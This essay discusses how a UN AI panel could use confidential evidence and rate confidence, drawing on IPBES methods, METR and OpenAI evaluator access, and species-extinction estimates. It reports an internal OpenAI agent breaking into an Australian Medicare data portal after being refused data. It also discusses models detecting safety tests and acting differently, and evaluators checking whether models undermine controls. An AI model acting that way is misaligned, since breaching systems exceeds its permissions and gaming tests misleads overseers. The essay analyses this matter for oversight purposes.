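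Employees fall between the two cases. An engineer who knows about a failed safety test has evidence that the company ought to disclose, but she could lose her job for revealing it. The panel should use her evidence only with her consent and let her decide whether anyone learns her name, but her employer should not have a veto.

A panel cannot require companies to disclose information. That requirement has to come from legislation or from agreements with governments, and for now outsiders mostly see what companies choose to show them.

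### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

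METR had by then been examining internal data for two months to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, included about fifteen interviews, and involved no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

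A panel could learn much from this that was not in Anthropic's publications. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A panel with only the public version would not have known about that doubt. METR drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

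The panel could not have checked how METR reached its conclusions. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. A UN panel probably couldn't get the evidence by asking either.

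METR also did not try the unreleased models. Brinsa notes that it worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the models. The panel would therefore have learned about the pace of research but little about how those models behave.

The amount a company redacts is a poor guide to its openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication entirely, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. Their review was relatively light and used only the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen far more material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A panel needs to know what evaluators asked for and received, as well as what the company removed.

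Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic for any of this to count as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer, but the evidence on independence is mixed. METR published a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's public one, but White says that Anthropic broadly agrees with it, and Anthropic's chief executive had already been arguing that AI progress was too fast. Publishing a finding that Anthropic disliked would be a better test of METR's independence.

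### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will work inside the company. The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect things like deception. They may examine at least one model that exists only inside the company, but may not publish results about it. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI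 Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of the pilot's conditions, under which Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

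Contact with staff is also restricted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that employees are the ones who help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

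In early December 2026 a panel could learn only the terms of these assessments, because most of the results will come in 2027. The results may still arrive in time for the UN Panel's first comprehensive report. The Panel should then be able to read independent judgements of OpenAI's tests, as well as METR's account of misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It will not learn from Transluce how the internal-only models performed, and it is unlikely to hear about a problem known only to an employee whom OpenAI did not approve for interview. Goodfire's work will help a panel less, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

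### The Medicare portal

In the third case, nobody had agreed to show outsiders anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

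OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email during a routine check the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

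The UN Panel had published its brief on OpenAI's agents two days earlier. The Medicare breach was directly relevant, and OpenAI had known about it for at least forty days, but a panel that relied on public sources could not have included it. After the announcement, a panel could learn roughly what had happened, but the detailed timeline came out only on 23 November, because a senator had asked for the documents. Even now a panel could not tell how many similar cases OpenAI's review might have missed, because only the company has the records of those runs.

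The delay had three parts: up to 54 days before OpenAI's security team documented the breach, 29 more before the company told anyone in Australia, and another nine before the news reached the top of the government. A duty to report known incidents promptly would have shortened only the middle part. Shortening the first would also require a duty on companies to look for incidents, and governments could shorten the last by giving companies a staffed address for reports about AI.

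### A procedure for unpublished evidence

An AI panel could start with a call for evidence that stays open all year, so that someone who sees a problem doesn't have to wait for the next report. It should accept voice messages and short notes in many languages, since the nurse in Nigeria will not write a paper. The panel should also invite evidence directly from evaluators and incident responders, because IPBES's community respondents found that broad calls alone were not enough.

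IPBES's experience suggests that the panel should hire readers before it opens its call for submissions. This need not be expensive. If 600 submissions arrived in a year and each took two hours to read, check and answer, the work would take 1,200 hours, or roughly two thirds of a full-time job.

Company employees need protection when they testify. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith, and OpenAI's published background to the policy confirms their right to report to government agencies. The agencies it names are all American, and an employee could reasonably doubt that a UN panel counts as a government agency. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI, which presses AI companies to do so, compared the companies. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, one of whom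 had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons, the firings may make their former colleagues more reluctant to testify.

A panel cannot protect anyone from a lawsuit or dismissal, and should tell witnesses so. It can let two or three named people take the testimony and keep the witness's identity from everyone else, including other panel members. Withholding the name may not be enough, because if only five engineers know a fact, publishing it could expose the one who spoke. In that case, the panel could use the testimony only to decide what to ask the company openly. It should not adopt the rule that a company must confirm what its employees say, but it should look for a second source before relying on a serious allegation.

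The panel should record who read each submission, whether the authors used it, and where they used it or why they did not. Every contributor would receive the entry for their own submission, which would address the complaint that IPBES participants could not trace their input. A public version would leave out confidential names and details. The record would also show which requests companies declined, much as Transluce plans to do, though a refusal does not prove that the evidence is bad.

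Finally, the panel needs a label for claims it could not check. The label should identify who has seen the evidence and who could remove parts of it. For METR's main finding, it might read, "METR saw internal data, Anthropic redacted much of it, and the panel has not seen the redacted part." The label should be blunter for a claim that rests only on a company's word. For community knowledge, it should name the people who checked the claim by their own methods, because "unverified" would be wrong if a village's most experienced fishers had already debated the claim thoroughly. The label is separate from the panel's judgement of how strong the evidence is, since a claim can have a plausible source and fit everything else the panel knows even though no panel member could examine it.

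## Rating confidence when evidence is thin

IPBES authors must tell governments how far to trust each conclusion, using a fixed set of phrases called confidence terms. The 2018 IPBES guide requires these terms in the executive summary of each chapter and in the summary for policymakers. In the rest of a chapter, authors may use them where they describe a range of views, but they must never use them casually. A minister who reads "well established" in a report on bees and again in one on degraded land should be able to assume that both teams meant the same thing.

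### The four boxes

For each finding, authors judge the quantity and quality of the evidence and the level of agreement. IPBES calls the resulting grid, with evidence on one axis and agreement on the other, the four-box model. The examples below come from the 2016 pollinator assessment, as reprinted in the IPBES guide.

| Term | Evidence | Agreement | What it means | Pollinator finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
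| Well established | Robust | High | A comprehensive synthesis, or several independent studies that agree | On farmland, wild bees become much less abundant and diverse over a few hundred metres as one moves away from field margins and patches of natural habitat |
| Established but incomplete | Limited | High | General agreement, but few studies and no comprehensive synthesis, or studies that address the question imprecisely | Many wild bees and butterflies have declined in north-west Europe and North America |
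| Unresolved | Robust | Low | Several independent studies whose conclusions conflict | Managed honey bees and their escaped descendants have changed the pattern of visits to native plants |
| Inconclusive | Limited or none | Low | A suggestion or speculation | None in the guide |

The nearest thing to an example for the last box, "inconclusive", is a message about genetically modified crops that resist insects. Farmers who plant them may spray less insecticide, which could help pollinators, but the message lists the effect on pollinator numbers as "unknown" and includes no confidence term. IPBES expects authors to use "inconclusive" rarely, and only for matters that science has not established but that policymakers or other readers care about. Many of the questions governments ask about AI catastrophe fit that description, so an AI panel would need this box far more often than IPBES does.

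If nobody has studied a question but every expert has the same hunch, the hunch would fall under "established but incomplete" on the grid, because evidence is low and agreement is high. That rating is too generous, and the written definition prevents it by requiring at least some studies. The IPBES glossary defines "inconclusive" as "limited evidence, recognising major knowledge gaps" and does not mention agreement, so under that wording the hunch would be inconclusive. An AI panel should adopt the stricter reading, because AI researchers share many expectations that nobody has tested.

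At the other end of the scale, authors can divide "well established" into "very well established" and "virtually certain". When the evidence is overwhelming, IPBES advises them to state the finding as plain fact, without a confidence term.

Confidence terms do not express probabilities. "Unresolved" does not mean a 50% chance, and a finding about a rare event can be well established. If many good trials agreed that a certain dose of a pesticide kills one bee in a thousand, that low figure would be well established.

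### The likelihood scale

For probabilities, IPBES has a second set of terms, adapted from a 2010 guidance note for IPCC authors:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

The figure in the 2018 guide has the inequality signs reversed for the last three bands, so "exceptionally unlikely" appears to mean above 1%. The guide's text correctly gives "unlikely" as 0–33%.

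The likelihood bands overlap on purpose. An outcome with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. An author who writes "likely" makes the weaker claim, so they can be surer that the true figure lies within the band. IPBES tells authors to start in the middle of the scale, ask whether they have enough quantitative information to move to "likely" or "unlikely", and only then consider the extremes.

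Authors may use the scale only for a well-defined outcome, and only when they have probabilistic information from statistical analysis of observations or from models. They combine this information with expert judgement, but the guide does not offer judgement alone as a sufficient basis. If the information supports a best estimate, they should give the range, such as 90–95%, instead of a term from the scale. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The guide also recommends reporting a figure in both its positive and negative forms, because people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

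"Virtually certain" appears on both the confidence scale and the likelihood scale. As a confidence term it means very robust data from many times and places with almost no disagreement, while as a likelihood term it means a probability above 99%. Authors distinguish the two by putting confidence terms in brackets after the statement and likelihood terms in italics within it, but most ministers won't know this convention. An AI panel should avoid the confusion by using different words on each scale.

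### How authors should reach a rating

Groups tend to converge on a view that someone has expressed and then become overconfident in it. IPBES therefore suggests that each author write down a rating before the discussion starts. Suppose a chapter has six authors, three of whom would privately choose "unresolved". If the senior author opens the meeting by calling the finding well established, each of those three may assume that no one else doubts it. If all six first write down their ratings and then compare them, they can see that half the team has doubts.

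The guide also asks authors to notice when people change their ratings because of the group, and to leave time to review such changes. It does not say what should happen to the slips afterwards. An AI panel should keep them, because a review editor would want to know if most members moved towards the chair's rating within an hour when nobody had produced new evidence.

The guide defines agreement as concurrence in the data, in the literature and among experts generally, "not just across the author team", so agreement among the authors alone is not enough. Six like-minded authors could all write "well established" in private and still be wrong about the state of their field.

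Authors must then write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how they chose the term. In it, they describe the type, quantity, quality and consistency of the evidence and the level of agreement, and explain how they reconciled different lines of evidence. Readers find the account by following references in curly brackets. The finding about bees and field margins, for instance, ends with {3.2.2, 3.2.3}, which leads to two sections of chapter 3 and from there to the original studies. A bibliography can't replace this account because it doesn't show why authors trusted one study more than another.

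When one finding depends on another, authors should rate it separately. Suppose farmers will probably adopt a new pesticide (70%), wild bees will probably decline if they do (70%), and fruit harvests will probably fall if the bees decline (70%). Each step counts as "likely" on the IPBES scale, but the chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, just inside the "about as likely as not" range. Authors who called the whole sequence likely because each step was likely would overstate its probability by about a factor of two.

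Finally, IPBES asks authors not to avoid controversial events to reach consensus, and gives the example of events with high consequences but extremely low probability. Such an event is tempting to leave out because the team can finish sooner without it and the omission makes no finding false. The instruction matters more because neither scale measures severity, so a finding about a slightly smaller apple crop and one about mass starvation can both be rated "well established".

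### Why confidence may be low

Two findings can deserve the same low confidence rating for different reasons, and the reason determines what anyone can do about it. The guide lists four sources of low confidence, and authors should name any prominent source in the traceable account.

| Source | IPBES example | Can it be reduced? | Can it be quantified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or ambiguous words | "Human welfare", "pollination deficits" | Yes | No |
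| Inherently unpredictable systems | Local pollination, which varies with weather and markets | No | Yes |
| Limits of data and method | Effects of pesticides on pollinators in the field | Yes | Yes |
| Different understandings of the world | Whether organic farming is good for nature | Sometimes | No |

The organic farming example is a dispute about values, which more data will not settle. Someone who values wild nature beyond the farm may prefer intensive farming because it uses less land, while someone who cares most about the birds and insects on the farm may prefer organic methods. IPBES recommends that authors acknowledge and set out the different frameworks, perhaps with methods that score each option on several criteria.

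Vague words have the easiest remedy, which is to agree on a definition. Besides the terms in the table, the guide lists "risks" as a vague word, and an AI panel would have to define it as carefully as "safety" or "loss of control".

### Rewording findings towards what is known

One of the guide's instructions works against the others. IPBES asks authors to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible, by rewording their findings "in terms of what is known rather than unknown". Its reason is that decision-makers should be able to see clearly what is known. IPBES keeps the rule in the undated web edition of the guide, where the advice on confidence is worded as it was in 2018.

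This has some merit. A minister deciding whether to license beehives in a nature reserve needs findings she can rely on, and a page of unresolved ones offers little help. Rewording can also improve a sloppy sentence by separating the well-established part from the less certain part. The guide recommends this for mixed findings, with the well-established part first and the less certain part second or in a sentence of its own.

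But the rule can also make a dispute disappear. The pollinator assessment's one unresolved finding in the guide is that managed honey bees and their escaped descendants have changed the pattern of visits to native plants. An author who wanted a better term could write instead:

*Managed honey bees and their escaped descendants visit native plants in regions to which people have introduced them (well established).*

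The new sentence is true. Neither side would object to it, and a reviewer who checked it against the literature would find no mistake. But it leaves out the only thing the two sides disagree about, which is whether the honey bees' arrival changed anything. The minister with the nature reserve would reasonably conclude that scientists agreed about honey bees.

A different rewording would obey the rule and keep the dispute:

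*Several independent studies have examined whether managed honey bees change visits to native plants, and their conclusions conflict (well established).*

People can also know that a dispute exists. The pollinator authors did much the same for a gap in the data when they wrote that most insect pollinators "have not been assessed at the global level" and rated this well established. An AI panel could therefore keep the rule, provided the reworded finding still answers the original question. If it answers an easier one, the authors should restore the original finding and its confidence term.

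Without that condition, the rule distorts a report as a whole. A chapter might cover ten questions, of which science has settled four. If the authors replace the other six findings with narrower statements that nobody disputes, the reader sees ten well-established findings and concludes that the field is mature. The loss would be worst for improbable catastrophes, which seldom have good evidence behind them. Authors who concentrate on what is well established will tend to leave them out, although the same guide asks them not to.

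Confidence terms can also be lost between the detailed findings and the key messages. The detailed findings of the pollinator summary rate the estimate that 16.5% of vertebrate pollinators face global extinction as "established but incomplete". The corresponding key message, which IPBES presents as a model of how to combine findings, gives the same figure without a confidence term. The message attributes the figure to the Red List, the standard international register of threatened species, but a journalist who read only the key messages would not learn its confidence rating.

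### What the AI reports use instead

Neither of the two main international reports on AI sets out a scale like this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses no fixed confidence terms in its preliminary report. It uses ordinary words such as "may", "could" and "likely", cites sources by number, and lists some gaps in the evidence. It also states that the report represents a "broad consensus" among members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Readers can learn something from that about agreement within the Panel, but not about agreement among researchers generally or the evidence for any particular sentence.

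The introduction to the 2026 Safety Report defines no scale either, but Bengio and colleagues do say there that the evidence is uneven. They consider it robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that may come from future capabilities, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their chapters on individual risks also include passages on gaps in the evidence. Such passages can explain a doubt better than any label, and an AI panel should keep them even if it adopts confidence terms. They are less useful for comparing risks, because their wording differs from one risk to the next.

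Ordinary words also make it hard to tell whether a panel has changed its mind or only its phrasing. The UN Panel's preliminary report contains three versions of one claim. One heading says that AI models "may understand when they are being tested". The executive summary treats the ability as real and growing, at least in leading systems. A later passage says that models are learning to detect tests. The title of the article cited under the heading (Needham et al., 2025) says that language models "often know" when they are being evaluated. With a fixed scale, the members would have had to settle on one version.

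### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues report growing experimental evidence that models can tell tests from real use, and say that this has become more common since their previous report. This matters because governments and companies rely heavily on tests before release. If a model behaves well only because it has detected a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

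In the claim "Models can recognise that they are being tested", "recognise" can mean at least three things. A model may correctly identify a test when a researcher asks it to, mention the possibility unprompted in its written reasoning, or behave differently because of it. Regulators worry about the last, and evidence for the first does not prove it. The claim looks like a good candidate for "well established" because several studies agree, but confidence in it is low because the wording is vague. Defining "recognise" would remove much of that uncertainty.

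The four boxes help here because they force authors to split the sentence into separate findings. A panel might report that some leading models can distinguish test settings from real use (well established), and that this causes safety tests to understate the danger of those models (established but incomplete). The second finding depends on the first and also needs evidence about behaviour, so it should have its own rating. It is established but incomplete because researchers broadly agree that the problem is serious, but existing experiments address the question imprecisely. They can show that a model holds back in a test built for the purpose, but not how often this has spoiled a real safety evaluation.

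A panel might also be able to use numbers in this case, because a laboratory can give a named model a thousand transcripts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and count how many it sorts correctly. No comparable count is possible for the other two claims.

### Biological misuse

The second claim is that AI raises the danger of biological misuse by private groups, such as terrorists. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes two statements about this in a single entry of its list of evidence gaps, and they should get different confidence terms. It says studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents. It also says that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

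A panel could call it well established that AI systems can provide information and advice relevant to making biological weapons, because there is plenty of evidence for it. According to Bengio and colleagues, one study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and by 2025 leading models approached or exceeded expert performance on a range of related tests.

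It is harder to tell whether this helps a beginner to do anything. Researchers study the question by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Asking anyone to make a weapon would be illegal and unsafe, so they use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no effect, generally not statistically significant, but that a more recent one found that AI without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. They cite Anthropic for the recent study, so the developer was testing its own product.

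Rating these studies "unresolved" because their conclusions conflict would be misleading, since they did not test the same thing. The earlier studies used weaker models. Bengio and colleagues add that those studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that they quickly went out of date. Both sets of results could be correct for the models tested. Pollinator research has a milder version of this problem, since bee populations also change, but more capable AI models appear every few months. A confidence term for AI should therefore come with a date and the names of the models to which it applies.

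For recent models, the claim that AI helps beginners with some of the laboratory work involved is probably "established but incomplete". Few studies exist, and they address the question imprecisely because they have to use substitutes. Confidence is low because of limits in data and method, which better trials could partly overcome. However, some of the missing evidence is classified, and researchers may withhold results because publishing them would be dangerous.

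The full claim, that AI raises the danger of a pandemic, also requires a group that wants to cause one, obtains the materials, completes the work and releases something that spreads. Experts still debate whether AI mainly enables novices or makes people with existing expertise more efficient, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. The direction of the effect looks established but incomplete, while its size is inconclusive, so using one confidence term for both would misrate one of them.

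### Loss of control

The third claim is that highly autonomous systems may escape human control with catastrophic results. The word "may" makes it almost impossible to rate. If it means only that nobody can rule the outcome out, most experts could agree, and the claim might even be rated well established. But a minister is more likely to read it as a warning that the outcome is a serious prospect, and experts disagree profoundly about that. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, some consider them likely, and others think them improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

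The claim also joins observations about today's systems to forecasts about later ones. Here is how a panel might take it apart, with the terms that the published evidence seems to support:

| Finding | Type | Term |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes break instructions and get around restrictions | Observation | Well established |
| Nobody yet has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems | Observation about the state of research | Well established |
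| Future systems will be able to escape human control permanently | Forecast | Inconclusive |
| Systems with that ability would use it | Forecast, conditional on the ability | Inconclusive |
| The result would be catastrophic | Forecast, conditional on the escape | Inconclusive |

The first row rests on laboratory experiments and real cases, including the OpenAI incident of 2026. For the second row, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that reliable methods are lacking, and Bengio and colleagues call the alignment of AI with human intentions an open scientific problem. They also conclude that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up into a loss of control. That conclusion dates from February 2026, before the OpenAI incident. But people could still stop the agents in that incident, so it adds much more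 evidence to the first row than to the last three.

Giving the whole claim a single rating would mislead readers whichever rating the panel chose. "Established but incomplete" would make the forecasts seem more credible than they are because of the evidence from observations. If the panel chose "inconclusive", a government might overlook that agents already break instructions, which it has reason to act on whatever it believes about the distant future. The 2024 interim report avoided this problem by separating the broad agreement that systems known at the time posed no significant risk of this kind from the disagreement about later systems.

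An AI panel should also record agreement among studies separately from agreement among experts. In the IPBES definitions, "agreement" mostly means that studies reach the same conclusions, and for bees this usually goes together with agreement among experts. In AI, researchers who accept the same experiments may still disagree about what they imply for a far more capable model. The panel should explain in its traceable account which kind of disagreement kept the rating low.

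A confidence scale would also have exposed an oddity in the UN Panel's report. The Panel lists biological misuse among its evidence gaps but not loss of control, even though it says elsewhere that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. The list only gives examples, so the omission need not mean anything, but a reader could easily conclude that scientists understand loss of control better than biological misuse. The Safety Report does not support that conclusion, and members would have been very unlikely to reach it if they had rated the two side by side.

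"Inconclusive" has a drawback of its own. The guide's definition speaks of "suggestion or speculation", and a busy minister may take the term to mean that the danger is small. It means only that the evidence cannot show whether the danger is small or large. The guide's advice on framing, to report the chance of surviving along with the chance of dying, suggests a remedy. A panel could rate the opposite claim as well:

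*Highly autonomous AI systems will escape human control (inconclusive).*

*Highly autonomous AI systems will remain under human control (inconclusive).*

Anyone who wanted to cite the first line as a reason to relax would have to explain away the second.

The panel can't use the likelihood scale here, because that requires a record of past escapes to analyse or a tested model that predicts them, and nobody has either. "About as likely as not" would be particularly wrong, because it means a probability of between a third and two thirds, which the panel has no basis for claiming. Experts give probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but these are personal judgements, and a panel that reports them should keep them separate from its confidence terms.

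## Turning sparse data into a headline number

Newspapers seldom report an assessment's confidence terms, but they do report its numbers. When IPBES released the summary of its Global Assessment in May 2019, the most widely repeated finding was that around one million animal and plant species are threatened with extinction. Most of those species have no scientific name, and the assessment estimated the figure, rather than counting species, from a handful of inputs, one of which it described as tentative. Governments will want a similar number from an AI panel for the probability of a catastrophe, and the panel will have far less evidence to calculate it from.

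### From 8.1 million species to one million

Andy Purvis of the Natural History Museum in London was a coordinating lead author of the assessment and worked on the estimate. He explains in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'* that the team started from a total of 8.1 million animal and plant species, of which 5.5 million are insects. They based the share under threat on the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List, in which an average of about 25% of species were threatened across the assessed groups. The sparse data on insects suggested 10–15%, so the team used 10%.

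| Group | Species | Share threatened | Threatened species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 5.5 million | 10% | 0.55 million |
| Other animals and plants | 2.6 million | 25% | 0.65 million |
| Total | 8.1 million | | 1.2 million |

They rounded the total down to one million because the inputs were too imprecise for anything finer.

Purvis's published accounts contain two slips. He gives 25% of 2.6 million as 625,000, when it is 650,000, and he says that insects make up three quarters of the total, when 5.5 million out of 8.1 million is 68%. Neither matters much. If three quarters of the species were insects, the sum would be 1.1 million, which rounds to the same headline number. Readers can check this because Purvis published the inputs.

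The total of 8.1 million is itself an estimate, because only about 1.7 million animal and plant species have names. In *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* (2011), Camilo Mora and colleagues noted that the best available figures had been taxonomists' opinions, which ranged from 3 to 100 million and which critics considered subjective and poorly supported. Mora's team instead used a consistent pattern, seen in well-studied groups, in the number of families per order, genera per family and species per genus. Biologists have already found most of the orders and families in other groups, so the team could extend the pattern to predict how many species remain undiscovered. According to STEP, an Australian conservation group, the method gave 7.77 million animal species and 298,000 plant species. It also gave 611,000 species of fungi, which the IPBES figure leaves out.

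### How far the inputs move the answer

The insect share is the weakest input, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of insects threatened | Threatened species in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 million |
| 10% | 1.2 million |
| 15% | 1.5 million |
| 24% | 2.0 million |

The species total matters even more. Purvis says most recent, careful estimates lie between 5 and 20 million. If insects made up the same share of species, about 0.7 million species would be under threat at the lower total and about 3 million at the higher. If 15% of insects were threatened, the higher total would give 3.6 million. The authors' own ranges therefore allow anything from 0.7 to 3.6 million, and the published figure is near the bottom. They chose it partly because they wanted any error to be on the low side.

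The summary for policymakers conveyed some of this doubt. In its detailed findings, the 25% figure for well-studied groups is "well established", while the 10% figure for insects and the resulting million are both "established but incomplete". But the key message at the front gives the million without a confidence term, as happened with the pollinator assessment's figure for vertebrates.

Since then the species total has become less certain. Colwell, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, put the number of insect species at 14 to 20 million or more, against a consensus of about six million. They analysed the DNA of 1.6 million insects from fifteen traps in north-west Costa Rica and found 53,945 species. To estimate how many species the traps had missed, they looked at one subfamily of parasitic wasps that they had also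 collected in other ways. The traps had caught 388 of an estimated 2,394 species in that subfamily, or 16%. If the traps caught the same share of other insect species, the area has about 333,000 insect species. The world has roughly 61 times as many tree species as that area, and multiplying by 61 gives 20 million insect species worldwide. Using mammals, amphibians or giant silk moths instead of trees gives lower figures, down to 14 million.

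Fattorini and Borges objected that the estimate depended on several successive inferences whose combined uncertainty nobody had measured. In *Reply to Fattorini and Borges*, Colwell, Guzman and colleagues (2026) agreed that an estimate becomes less rigorous with every step whose uncertainty is unknown, but replied that they had used only three steps. Their confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in the worldwide number of trees or moths, so they compared four reference groups to show how much the choice of group matters. Some earlier estimates of 20 million insects assumed that each known species conceals several others that only DNA can tell apart. *How many species are there on Earth?* warns that undiscovered species may conceal fewer, so those totals may be too high.

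If the new totals are right, the estimate of one million threatened species rises to 2.1–2.7 million with 10% of insects threatened, and to 4–5.5 million with 24%.

### The attacks of 2019

*U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct*, an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, made several of the objections that IPBES had to answer. It counted the threatened species in groups that the summary had singled out, such as amphibians and sharks, and reached only about 3,680. It concluded that the real boost to the total came from insects. But insects account for less than half of the 1.2 million, and the same calculation would still give 650,000 if no insects were threatened.

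Reason also argued from past extinctions. About 800 species are known to have died out since 1500, or some 16 per decade, which is only twice the natural rate for a planet with 8 million species. Reason conceded that this implausibly assumes no unknown species died out. Purvis replied in *A million threatened species?* that extinctions are hard to confirm and that people look for them thoroughly in only a few groups. Birds and mammals have better records, and about 1.5% of their species have died out since 1500. That is 29 extinctions a year per million species, nearly 300 times the natural rate Reason used.

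Reason then assumed that extinctions would run at 1,000 times the natural rate and calculated that 64,000 species would disappear by 2100. It called this 0.08% of all species, but the correct figure is 0.8%. Its larger mistake was to compare the result with the assessment's figure of a million, which was the number of species *threatened* with extinction. According to Purvis, the mildest of the three Red List categories of threat, "Vulnerable", implies at least a 10% chance of extinction within a century. If all million species faced only that minimum risk, about 100,000 would die out in the next hundred years and half the million in about 600. Many are in worse categories, so the expected number is higher, but it is not a million by 2100. IPBES was partly responsible for the confusion, because its key message said that the species "already face extinction, many within decades".

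Other critics pointed out that IUCN listed fewer than 28,000 threatened species. Purvis answered that these were the documented cases among nearly 100,000 species assessed, and that IUCN had never presented them as a world total. IUCN agreed, and said that making an overall estimate was beyond the Red List's mandate but appropriate for researchers such as the IPBES authors.

Reason also cited a 1970 prediction that at least three quarters of all animal species would be extinct within 25 years. Purvis replied that some earlier reports had counted species *committed* to extinction, which have too little habitat to survive in the long run but have not yet died out. That may excuse some of the old forecasts, but not this one as Reason reports it. Past failed forecasts are a good reason to check a new estimate, and critics could have done so more easily with the chapter. IPBES's *Chapter 2.2 Status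 and Trends* (2019) explains that chapters normally come out months after the Plenary. IPBES released this one early, in draft, because of high interest, but not until 31 May, weeks after the headline.

In his reply, Purvis supported the estimate better by explaining its inputs than by questioning his critics' motives and competence. He declared his own interest as an author, and some of his criticism may have been deserved, but none of it affects the multiplication behind the estimate.

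Doubts also came from people who wanted IPBES to succeed. STEP wondered whether the exercise was meaningful with such broad assumptions, and suggested that percentages for well-known groups, such as "70% of plants", might be more informative. Those percentages can also mislead, because they cover only the species chosen for assessment. In Europe, later assessments of a different selection of plants found 27% threatened.

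### Did later work support the figure?

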